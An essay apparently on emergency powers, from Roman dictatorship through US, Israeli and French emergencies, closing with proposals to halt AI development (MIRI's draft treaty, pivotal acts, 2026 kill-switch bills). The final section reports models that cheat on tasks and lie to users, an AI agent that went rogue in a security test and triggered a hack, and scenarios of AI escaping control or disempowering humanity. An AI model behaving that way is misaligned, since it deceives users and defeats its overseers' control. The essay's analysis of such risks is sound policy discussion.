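Ackerman hoped that a separate emergency regime would keep decisions like *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) out of ordinary law. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the military's expulsion of Japanese Americans from their homes. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later government with a plausible emergency. Tribe and Gudridge's deeper worry was that people would forget such decisions, when they could learn from remembering how they once justified a terrible wrong. They preferred to let courts work through each crisis under the ordinary constitution, as American judges had done for almost twenty years in Cold War security cases.

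The history of *Korematsu* gives each side some support. By the 1980s hardly any constitutional scholar defended the decision, and in 1988 Congress voted to compensate people who had been interned. Memory of the wrong helped bring this about, but it took 44 years from the ruling. Ackerman's plan would also preserve more memory of such wrongs than his critics acknowledged, since it required a public inquiry within a year.

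### Did Ackerman misread Rome?

Ackerman took the Roman dictatorship as his inspiration. He wrote that a dictator could serve for only six months, that nobody could renew the term, and that none of about ninety dictators broke the rule. Van den Berge objects to Ackerman's "misplaced confidence" in these formal limits. The six long terms that de Wilde found contradict Ackerman's account, as do the dictatorships of Sulla and Caesar.

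The mistake does little to weaken the escalator, because Ackerman didn't want to copy the Roman office. He thought it absurd to replace an experienced president or prime minister with a temporary dictator just as a crisis began. He borrowed only the idea that political rivals should restrain one another.

The question of what restrained Roman dictators matters for Ackerman's confidence that his design would work. If the main restraints were good faith, citizen soldiers and rival magistrates, a country can't get the same result simply by adopting a time limit. Ackerman's opposition committees resemble those restraints more than the six-month rule he admired does.

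He was right that a Roman consul could not appoint himself dictator. Since the power would go to someone else, the consul had a reason to resist a dictatorship unless it was necessary.

### Presidents who declare their own emergencies

American presidents have no such reason to hesitate. Levinson and Balkin contrast the Roman separation with a pattern in which the president announces a crisis and asks Congress for new powers. Congress usually agrees and almost never repeals the powers, so later presidents can use them for quite different purposes. In this pattern, a president doesn't need to claim a right to break the law, because existing laws already give him enormous discretion.

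In 2019 President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to obtain money for a wall. Weitzman (2021) calls the emergency a pretext and uses it to show the weakness of the National Emergencies Act of 1976, as amended. He also argues that any emergency powers belong to Congress alone, which may lend them to a president.

Levinson and Balkin concluded that a republic has to design the structure of emergency power before an emergency, even if it can't foresee the danger. To restore the Roman separation, the United States could let Congress declare an emergency and leave the president to use the powers. A standing body chosen by both parties could declare it instead, which would be faster than waiting for Congress. The president should not be able to dismiss the body's members, or he would in effect still be appointing himself.

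Neither arrangement would be enough if the president's party controlled Congress and did whatever he asked. The powers would also need expiry dates, or a future president could still use them.

The problem extends beyond the presidency. Levinson and Balkin describe "distributed dictatorships", in which specialised agencies hold powers that nobody can effectively review. Their examples are the Federal Reserve's response to the 2008 financial crisis and the Centers for Disease Control's power to impose quarantines. An agency that decides both that an outbreak requires quarantine and who must stay indoors combines the same two roles as the president. Epidemiologists know more about outbreaks than members of Congress do, which is a good reason to give an agency both roles, but an outside body could still confirm or end the quarantine after a few days.

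### Emergency power by ordinary statute

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino noticed in *The Law of the Exception* (2004) that established democracies had largely stopped using the emergency clauses in their constitutions. When faced with terrorism or other dangers, their legislatures usually passed ordinary statutes that gave the executive extra powers. Ferejohn and Pasquino called this the legislative model and contrasted it with arrangements descended from the Roman dictatorship, in which the constitution provides for a separate emergency regime.

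Suppose a government wants to hold terrorism suspects for fourteen days instead of two. It might suspend the right to personal liberty under an emergency clause. Under the legislative model, parliament instead changes the detention law, and can set conditions, add an expiry date or repeal the change later. The constitution stays in force, so courts with the power of judicial review can still strike the statute down.

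A detention law is safer than a declared emergency in one respect. The holder's power clearly comes from a legislature that can take it back, so it fits the commissarial model well. But when a government declares an emergency, everyone can see that conditions are abnormal. A detention law looks like any other law, and after ten years police officers, judges and voters may see fourteen days' detention as normal. The statute can also let the government use the power against people who have nothing to do with the original danger.

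An expiry date would deal with much of this problem, but parliaments often omit one. Once a state of emergency has been turned into ordinary law, there is no longer a natural point at which somebody must declare it over.

### Break the law and admit it

All these designs assume that a government should meet an emergency with legal powers. In *Emergency Power and Two-Tiered Legality*, Bradley (2013) distinguishes two ways of keeping an American president within the law in a crisis. One is to apply the usual rules strictly, and the other is to read them more generously. A third approach is to let the president act outside the law.

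Oren Gross, an Israeli-American legal scholar, defended the third approach in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He thought officials might sometimes have to break the law to protect the public, and that they should do so openly. The public would then decide whether to approve their actions or let them face the legal consequences.

Suppose a police chief believes that a bomb is hidden somewhere in a block of 200 flats, and the law requires a separate warrant for each search. She orders her officers to search every flat without warrants. Under Gross's model, she announces that she broke the law, explains why, and accepts that she may lose her job or go to prison. Because she doesn't claim that the law allowed the searches, the warrant requirement remains intact for the next police chief.

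Gross's best argument is that this keeps emergency exceptions out of ordinary law. A court that stretches the rules on searches to excuse the police chief creates a precedent for less urgent cases, as Jackson feared in *Korematsu*. Gross also makes officials bear some personal risk, so they have a reason to break the law only when they are sure it is necessary.

Ackerman replies that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may keep breaking it. After an attack, they could encourage the public's panic and use it to justify a lasting regime of arbitrary power.

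Asking the public to judge also creates problems. Right after an attack, most people will probably approve of harsh measures against an unpopular minority, which has too few votes to change the result. Approval can also set a precedent, as at Rome, where the acquittal of Opimius changed the working rule without changing the statutes.

Gross's model therefore suits the police chief better than a president, because prosecutors and judges can punish her. Lincoln followed something like this model in 1861, but Congress could hardly have punished him.

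### Politics instead of law

In *The Executive Unbound*, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule went further than Gross. *Blank Checks, Insufficient Balances* (Ferejohn and Hills 2012) summarises their view that the old American system of checks and balances is obsolete in a large modern state. Posner and Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts can't manage crises well and don't effectively restrain presidents, who are better able to produce quick and coherent policies. They think politics restrains presidents instead, above all through elections and the need for public support.

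Much of this is accurate. American courts upheld the expulsion of Japanese Americans when it mattered, and Congress gave presidents powers that it then failed to take back. A lawyer who relies on either in the first week of a crisis will often be disappointed. But public opinion can make a president retreat even if no judge will order it.

Ferejohn and Hills accept many of the observations but answer that elections are too crude and too infrequent to replace daily supervision. A voter gets one choice every four years and has to judge taxes, schools, wars and secret prisons together. They also point out that Barack Obama, as president, used broad powers he had criticised and promised to give up as a candidate, including powers to maintain prisons abroad.

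Politics also depends on law more than Posner and Vermeule's contrast suggests. Voters can punish a president for torture only if they hear about it, and they often hear about it because a committee obtained documents or a judge held a hearing. They also need an election on a date that the president can't change. Hindenburg used his power to dissolve the Reichstag to time elections for political advantage.

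Posner has used Rome to argue that elaborate checks on the executive fail in a large state. He says the republic's many vetoes became unworkable as the empire grew and helped bring the republic down. Ferejohn and Hills reply that these vetoes had existed for centuries before Caesar, and that Romans often got past them by bargaining or bullying. The power of long-serving generals better explains the collapse, and that explanation does not support removing checks on a commander.

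### Has the exception become normal?

In *State of Exception* (English translation 2005), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued that suspending the law to protect it had become a normal way of governing rather than an interruption. Stephen Humphreys explains in *Legalizing Lawlessness* (2006), a review of the book, that Agamben treats the state of exception as a modern institution with roots in the French Revolution.

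Agamben took from Schmitt the idea that law withdraws in an emergency and leaves the government free to act. He concluded that law only appears to bind governments in ordinary times, and that a crisis reveals the unlimited power they had all along. In March 2020 he said the Covid pandemic had made this clear.

He had good reason to worry about emergencies that never end. Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its creation, and its parliament can renew it every year by a simple majority. People who have lived under emergency rules all their lives have no experience of normal rules to compare them with.

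But Agamben's description of what happens to the law in an emergency is mostly wrong. Scheppele (2023), in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government*, points out that governments usually alter the normal rules instead of abandoning law. The pandemic lockdowns were largely rules about who could leave home, which shops could open and how long the restrictions would last. Fitzpatrick and Joyce make the related philosophical point that an exception to the law is itself part of the law.

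This means opponents of an emergency can ask a court to strike down a specific regulation or persuade parliament to repeal it, which would be pointless if no law applied during the emergency. But a government can also dismantle a constitution through a series of detailed emergency rules.

Agamben's argument is also too broad to guide decisions. If a two-month lockdown and the Reichstag fire decree both reveal the same unlimited power, the theory can't explain why one government reopened the shops while the other destroyed the republic.

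### Legality by degrees

David Dyzenhaus, the critic of the Weimar judges, defends the rule of law in emergencies. In an essay for the New Rambler Review, he argues that officials who use force must be able to show legal authority for it, and that the person they use it against must be able to ask an independent institution whether that authority is valid. In his view, the authority must satisfy basic constitutional principles as well as the words of a statute.

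Suppose soldiers detain a journalist during an insurrection. They may have wider powers than the police had the month before, and a judge may have to hear some of the evidence in secret. But if no independent judge can ask why they are holding her, they are holding her by force alone. Dyzenhaus argues that a government cannot secure the people's safety this way, because "the people" are a community held together by law.

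Judges, however, tend to defer when governments say the danger is great. Dyzenhaus recognised this in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), where he distinguished legal black holes, which have no legal limits, from grey holes, whose limits are too weak to matter. He thought grey holes were worse because they make the government's actions look lawful. The Prussian judgment of 1932 is a good example of a grey hole.

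Dyzenhaus can fairly reply that those judges could have decided otherwise. He shows what a court owes the journalist, but a court may still fail to provide it.

In *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship*, the Canadian political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar argues that no state is ever ruled purely by law, and no emergency ruler is ever completely free to do as he wishes. She therefore rejects the choice between a normal state ruled by law and an exceptional one ruled by a person's will. Formal rules constrain rulers, but so do colleagues, customs, rivals and the officials who have to carry out orders.

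Her account fits the Roman evidence well, since informal limits did much to restrain emergency power there. Lazar (2013), in *Why Rome Didn't Bark in the Night*, adds that the Romans accepted emergency power as legitimate but were cautious about using it. She argues that Americans distrust such powers even though they use them often. A country that admits it will need these powers is more likely to discuss their limits before a crisis.

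Lazar's view that legality is a matter of degree is compatible with firm limits, although a critic could say that it makes it too easy to give up a little more legality each time. Machiavelli's consul who brings troops into the city for a good reason, for example, would be only slightly less lawful than before. But a legislature can recognise that power varies by degrees and still ban torture completely, just as a town can set a firm speed limit although danger increases gradually with speed.

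### Can a rule bind someone nobody can force?

In the earlier example of Ackerman's vote of 79 to 21, the emergency ends at midnight, but the president commands the army and says the prisoners will stay where they are.

Schmitt's admirers would say the rule has failed, because nobody can make the president obey it. Posner and Vermeule would wait to see whether the public turned against him. Dyzenhaus would answer that the president has lost his legal authority even if his soldiers still obey him, and that this matters because he has been asking people to obey him as president, not as the strongest man in the country.

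Dyzenhaus has the stronger argument as long as the president needs other people to carry out his orders. From midnight, each guard who keeps a cell locked commits a crime for which a later government may prosecute him, and the official who pays the guards may ask to see the law that authorises the payment. Some will obey anyway, but the vote gives all of them the same reason to refuse at the same moment, so nobody has to wait for a general to lead them.

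In Germany in 1933, the same effect worked in a ruler's favor. If Brecht was right that officials obeyed Hitler because he had come to power lawfully, some could have stopped obeying him if he had lost that legality, at least in the early months.

So a rule can bind a ruler whom nobody can force, but it works through the people who carry out his orders. It offers little protection when those people depend on him personally, as Sulla's soldiers did, or when he needs very few of them.

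## What happens to emergency powers in practice

Presidents rarely have to defy a vote like that one, because legislatures seldom try to end an emergency that the government wants to keep. More often, the outcome is decided when the powers are due to expire. Sometimes they lapse and the old rules apply again, and sometimes the government renews them for decades. In other cases, parliament writes the main powers into permanent law before the emergency officially ends, so the dates make the country look more normal than it is.

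### Forty-seven American emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has not stopped American emergencies from lasting for decades. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations from November 1979 to late June 2026, and at least 47 of them were still in force at the end of that period. Twenty-four of those were more than ten years old, and 12 had lasted at least twenty years.

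Most American national emergencies are less alarming than their number suggests, because much of what presidents do under them is ordinary foreign policy. Most rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president freeze foreign property and block transactions. Most Americans never notice them, including the one over Belarus. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, found that emergencies under this law often last nearly a decade. Until 2023 Congress had never tried to end one, and it had often told presidents to use the law to impose sanctions.

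The oldest US emergency still in force shows how the reason for an emergency can change. Jimmy Carter declared it in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran freed the last hostages in January 1981. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) renewed it in November 2026 for another year. The stated reasons are that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the January 1981 agreements that freed the hostages. The settlement of the original crisis has therefore become a reason to continue the emergency.

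The emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is also still in force. Trump renewed it in September 2026, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

Presidents have sometimes declared emergencies to fill gaps in ordinary law. They did so six times between 1983 and 2001 to keep export controls in force, because Congress had let the statute authorizing them expire. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, but Trump still renewed the 2001 emergency in August 2025.

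Renewal takes so little effort that a president can get the date wrong without much consequence. The Brennan Center notes that a separate Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal had come early. The president issued the next notice anyway.

A government can also declare an emergency again after it lapses. In May 2020 Trump declared an emergency over the security of the electricity grid, and nobody appears to have renewed it. In August 2026 he declared another on the same subject (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026).

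### What Congress lost in 1983

The border emergency of 2019 shows how much *INS v. Chadha* still matters. That 1983 ruling ended Congress's power to terminate an emergency without the president's agreement. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two thirds it needed. Under the 1976 rules, the two houses' votes would have ended the emergency that March.

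Joe Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office in January 2021, and Trump declared it again on his first day back in January 2025. That an election led to the emergency's end gives some support to Posner and Vermeule's view that politics restrains presidents more than law does. But the restraint took almost two years to arrive and lasted only until Trump returned to office after winning another election.

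Congress has also made little use of the powers it kept. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports that Congress has almost never held the act's six-monthly reviews. It also describes the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that would end every emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

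That bill would work like an ordinary sunset clause and would probably end many of the domestic emergencies. It might end fewer of the sanctions, since Congress wants most of them.

### The tariff ruling

In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and used them to put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over trade deficits and put tariffs on goods from most of the world. He described the deficits in the April order as "large and persistent", although an emergency is usually understood to be sudden and temporary.

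The government argued that judges could review the tariffs but not whether there was an emergency. It also said the law limited tariffs to urgent threats, to which one appeals judge replied, "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?"

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a narrower question, whether the 1977 act allows tariffs at all. On 20 February 2026 it ruled six to three that the act does not. The ruling upheld a lower court's decision against both sets of tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. The justices did not have to decide whether a trade deficit can be an emergency.

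Trump withdrew the tariffs the same day but kept the emergencies. In March he renewed the one over trade deficits for another year. He had also declared an emergency over Cuba in January, with tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* records that he dropped those tariffs and kept that emergency too. He can no longer use these emergencies to impose tariffs, as he had intended when he declared them, but they remain available for other measures.

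The ruling was a much stronger check than anything Congress had managed, but by then importers had been paying some of the tariffs for about a year. Levinson and Balkin's word "timely" applies to importers as well as to prisoners, since a small importer may go bankrupt before a refund arrives.

Courts can do less when a provision requires only a declaration of emergency. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 such provisions. One of them removes the limits on the president's power to direct investment in American industry, so after a declaration a judge can't find that the president has exceeded those limits.

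Diamond's main example is the emergency Trump declared in January 2025, citing an energy shortage. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration tried to block wind farms. A government that really feared a shortage would be unlikely to turn away new supply, so Diamond has good reason to call the emergency a way around environmental law. He wants judges to hold evidentiary hearings and look for pretexts when a president shows a pattern of abuse.

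Diamond also compares how often presidents have used emergency powers outside the 1977 act. If Trump keeps up the pace of his first year back in office, he will issue six and a half times as many such orders as the average for a presidential term this century. The figure is rough because the data cover orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", leave out agencies' own actions, and count a minor amendment the same as a sweeping new power. The increase is still too large for these flaws to explain.

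### Israel's emergency since 1948

Israel's provisional legislature declared a state of emergency on 19 May 1948, five days after independence, while five Arab armies were invading. The declaration had no end date until 1996, when a new basic law took effect that limited each declaration to one year. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, has renewed the state of emergency ever since.

Israel has had more reason than most countries to fear attack, but the danger alone doesn't explain why its state of emergency has continued through wars, truces and peace treaties. Over the years, the Knesset has passed laws that would stop applying as soon as the emergency ended. One, from 1979, lets the defence minister detain people without trial. Another, from 1957, lets ministers control the supply and price of goods and services, and they have used it for everyday economic regulation.

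So a member of the Knesset who thinks the country is fairly safe may still vote for renewal, because ending the state of emergency would now also remove part of the legal system without a replacement.

In 1999 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the Supreme Court to strike down the country's state of emergency. The court dismissed the case in 2012, noting that the government and the Knesset were working to separate ordinary laws from the emergency. As part of that work, a 2016 counter-terrorism law moved many old emergency provisions into permanent legislation. This makes the official emergency easier to end, but only because those powers would remain in force afterwards.

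### France, 2015 to 2017

On the night of 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law from the Algerian War. Prefects, who represent the national government in each département, could order house searches without a judge's approval. The interior minister could confine people to their homes for up to twelve hours a day.

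The government could use these powers for only twelve days without an act of parliament. Parliament extended them six times.

| Extension law | Emergency continued until | National Assembly vote | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | 26 February 2016 | 551 to 6 | The Paris attacks |
| 19 February 2016 | 26 May 2016 | 212 to 31 | The continuing threat |
| 20 May 2016 | 26 July 2016 | 46 to 20 | The European football championship and the Tour de France |
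| 21 July 2016 | January 2017 | 489 to 26 | The attack in Nice |
| 19 December 2016 | 15 July 2017 | 288 to 32 | The coming elections |
| 11 July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | 137 to 13 | Time to pass a permanent law |

On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that he would let the emergency expire on the 26th. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament then extended the emergency by six months.

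Ackerman's escalator would have made little difference if it counted only votes cast. It would have blocked only the May 2016 extension, and that by a single vote. If it counted all 577 deputies, the emergency would have ended in February 2016 unless another 135 had voted to extend it. They might well have turned up if the result had depended on them.

The 1955 law has another safeguard, similar to the one in Germany's enabling act of October 1923: an extension lapses fifteen days after the government resigns. When Prime Minister Manuel Valls resigned in December 2016 to run for president, parliament passed a new extension within the fifteen days. It added a clause so that the resignations expected after the 2017 elections would not end the emergency.

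French officials also used their emergency powers for purposes other than fighting terrorism. Before the United Nations climate conference in Paris in late 2015, the interior minister confined 24 environmental activists to their homes. France's highest administrative court upheld the orders it reviewed, partly because the police were too busy with the terrorist threat to deal with violent protests as well.

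Emmanuel Macron, who became president in May 2017, signed a new counter-terrorism law on 30 October, two days before the emergency ended. The law kept weaker versions of several emergency powers. Prefects could still have homes searched, but only with a judge's approval. The minister could no longer confine a suspect at home, but he could forbid the suspect to leave town and make him report to the police once a day. Prefects could also close places of worship and set up security zones.

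The French parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them to July 2021, and made them permanent that month. Suspects in France now have more protection than in 2016 but less than before the Paris attacks.

Parliament debated the French law, narrowed the powers and restored a role for judges, so it is hard to call the law a seizure of power. But since 2021 deputies have not had to ask whether France is still in danger, because the law no longer has an expiry date.

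Technology may make this outcome more common. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a foreign attack that uses AI against American infrastructure. The president orders automated surveillance of network traffic and screening of payments. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the systems. Rozenshtein thinks past emergencies were self-limiting because they were rare and eventually ended. The American list suggests that official emergencies stopped being self-limiting long before AI, but he is probably right that the surveillance systems would stay, since a government that has already paid for them has less reason to switch them off.

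### Emergencies that really ended

Finland is a clear case of a full return to normal. Its government declared a state of emergency over Covid on 16 March 2020. On 28 March it closed the borders of Uusimaa, the region around Helsinki, to stop about 1.7 million people from carrying the virus to the rest of the country. The closure could have lasted until 19 April, but the government lifted it on the 15th because it thought the closure was no longer necessary enough to be legal. The state of emergency and the special powers both ended on 16 June.

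Finland declared another emergency in March 2021 and ended it in late April. During those weeks the government proposed a bill to restrict people's movements in the worst-affected cities. Parliament's constitutional committee found the bill too vague, and the government withdrew it.

The United States has had a quieter success. In October 2009 Barack Obama declared an emergency over swine flu, which let the health department waive some rules for hospitals. The Brennan Center finds no sign that anyone renewed or formally ended it, so it expired a year later.

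The American Covid emergency lasted longer, from March 2020 to April 2023. According to the Brennan Center, it is the only one of the 91 emergencies that Congress has ended. Biden signed the resolution about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. The emergency might have had a much larger lasting effect if the Supreme Court had not blocked his use of it to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt.

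People could see these emergencies ending by following the number of patients in hospital. No similar figure exists for terrorism, because a year without attacks may mean that the danger has passed or that the powers are working. The closed border around Helsinki also annoyed a large share of Finland's voters, who wanted it reopened, while house arrest in France affected a few hundred people, and most voters had no personal reason to care when it ended.

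### Do emergencies damage democracies?

Cases like these can't show how often emergencies do lasting harm. Lührmann and Rooney tried to measure this in *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They compared periods with and without a state of emergency and found that democratic qualities were 59 percent more likely to decline during one. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), puts the figure at 75 percent.

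These percentages are relative increases in risk. If five in every hundred democracies would erode in a given year without an emergency, an increase of 59 percent would raise that to about eight, and an increase of 75 percent to nearly nine. That is a serious extra danger, but most democracies under an emergency would still not erode that year.

It is harder to tell whether the emergency caused the damage. A democracy with riots, a failing economy and a president who wants to stay in office for life is more likely to declare an emergency than a calm one. It is also more likely to erode, even if its constitution has no emergency clause. A researcher who compares the two countries will find that emergencies and erosion go together, and may blame the emergency for what the president would have done anyway. This is a selection problem, because countries that declare emergencies already differ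 from those that don't.

Lührmann and Rooney recognised this. They compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and also make the patient worse. Statisticians can adjust for riots or a recession, but they have no good measure of what a president intends to do.

Turkey shows that an emergency can be both a symptom and a cause of democratic decline. After part of the army attempted a coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government declared an emergency that lasted two years. It dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, and in April 2017 it held a referendum that replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. Erdoğan had wanted such a presidency for years, but the emergency let his government ban opposition rallies and close critical newspapers during the campaign, and the change passed with only 51 percent of the vote.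 Lührmann and Rooney, in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, use Turkey as a warning and note that international observers no longer consider it democratic.

When the Turkish emergency ended in July 2018, the new presidency remained, and parliament passed a law that kept several emergency powers for another three years. On a smaller scale, India's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Like Sulla, both governments made changes that did not depend on the emergency continuing.

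Studying natural disasters reduces the selection problem that arises in comparing calm countries with troubled ones, because no politician controls when a disaster strikes. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, for disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had expected the reverse, and they suspect that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries do choose their constitutions, and a state with weak hospitals and a history of coups may also give its president wide emergency powers. In that case, poor medical care could explain the deaths.

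Their finding that countries with wider emergency powers return to normal more slowly has a similar weakness, since a country may grant wider powers because it expects worse emergencies. Both results count against the assumption that a stronger executive always handles a crisis better, but neither shows how many lives a narrower clause would save.

The formal emergency may also matter less than what governments build around it. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy: emergency powers, a larger apparatus of repression, and a populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two do more damage than emergency powers. That would fit France, where the important change came in an ordinary statute.

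It would also mean that studies of declared emergencies miss some of the harm. A dataset of official start and end dates would count France as back to normal from November 2017, just as it would count Finland from June 2020. To tell the two countries apart, a researcher would have to check whether officials could still use each power after the emergency ended.

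## Which kind of dictatorship an enforced halt to AI would be

Proposals for stopping AI development differ mainly in who would do it: one company with very advanced AI, a government under a statute, or a body that many states create by treaty. No such company, government or treaty body exists yet, so we can only judge from the proposals what kind of power each would hold.

### Why some researchers want development stopped

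The people who want a halt mostly fear artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain this fear on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of such systems.

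Engineers produce an AI model's behaviour by running a training process that sets hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. The same methods might therefore produce a far more capable system with goals that nobody intended. If that system could permanently disempower humanity, people would have no chance to correct the mistake.

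Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more once AI outperforms humans at every task. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance is unacceptable, because nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely.

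How long a halt should last depends on the difficulty of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades.

A halt works only if someone can impose it on everyone who might otherwise continue. A company that stops alone merely falls behind, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

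### What a pivotal act is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, introduced the term "pivotal act". His definition, quoted in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He calls it a guarded term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and should not. A law that delays one laboratory by a year may be useful, but it is a pivotal act only if it greatly improves humanity's long-term chances.

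The definition does not require force. One example on the wiki page *Pivotal act* is an AI system that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. But the other example, from a dialogue between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, is to build tiny self-copying machines that spread through the air and melt every GPU, the kind of chip that trains most AI models. Nobody could then train a dangerous system, at least until factories had made more chips.

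Few people expect anyone to release such machines, but the example shows how much power a single decisive halt would require, and that whoever imposed it might not ask anyone first.

### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch knew several people who thought the best or only way to reduce the risk from AI was for a team with safe, advanced AI to shut down all its competitors by force, though not necessarily by hurting anyone. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he argues that the reasoning behind this plan is flawed and that an institution harms itself by believing in it. He was glad that the successful AI companies did not seem to believe in it.

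Suppose a company's staff expect to disable every competitor's computers one day. If others hear of this, competitors have a reason to hide their work and hurry, a government has a reason to seize the company before it can act, and an employee who dislikes the plan has a reason to leak it. This harm could come about years before the company has an AI system able to carry out the plan.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many people and institutions bring about the same change through many separate acts. He accepts that this takes more effort to coordinate, but thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risks. A commenter on *pivotal acts means something specific* objected that the term "pivotal act" encourages people to look for heroic actions, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways.

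Yudkowsky doubted that the gentler route existed. According to a commenter's paraphrase under *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he thought any act strong enough to work would probably be politically unacceptable, and he denied that Critch's own example was an exception.

The two men disagree mainly about whether institutions can act in time. Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI later drafted a treaty that depends on governments, inspectors and negotiation, which suggests that at least some of them think an institutional route is worth trying.

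### The draft treaty

Under MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, the states that join form a coalition governed by an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. The Council sets policy and the budget, appoints a director-general and approves inspections of suspected violations. Both members must agree to any new measure, and either can veto decisions by the technical body that carries out the treaty.

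The coalition would limit training, chips and research.

The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train a similar model from scratch, though people could keep using existing models.

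Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect data centres but hardly any private individuals.

The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

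The treaty would also affect states that never signed it. Members would deny them AI chips and the machines that make chips. If a government tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first try diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to disrupt the project. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these powers could help an authoritarian government. They answer that without a treaty, the first superintelligence would probably leave between one and ten people in control. That is a good argument against letting the race continue, but it applies just as well to a company that wins the race and then carries out a pivotal act.

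### The American bills of 2026

The bills before Congress are much more modest. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later, two House members, one from each party, proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model has taken a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). The department could give such orders only in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL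 TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

A lot depends on the word "risky", since software does things its developers did not intend every day.

Another bill from the same week, the FRONTIER Act, relies more on supervision. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face hack, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models.

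In October Politico published a confidential draft that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out for The Next Web when the government could block a model's release or use:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
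- It must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official may suspend a model.

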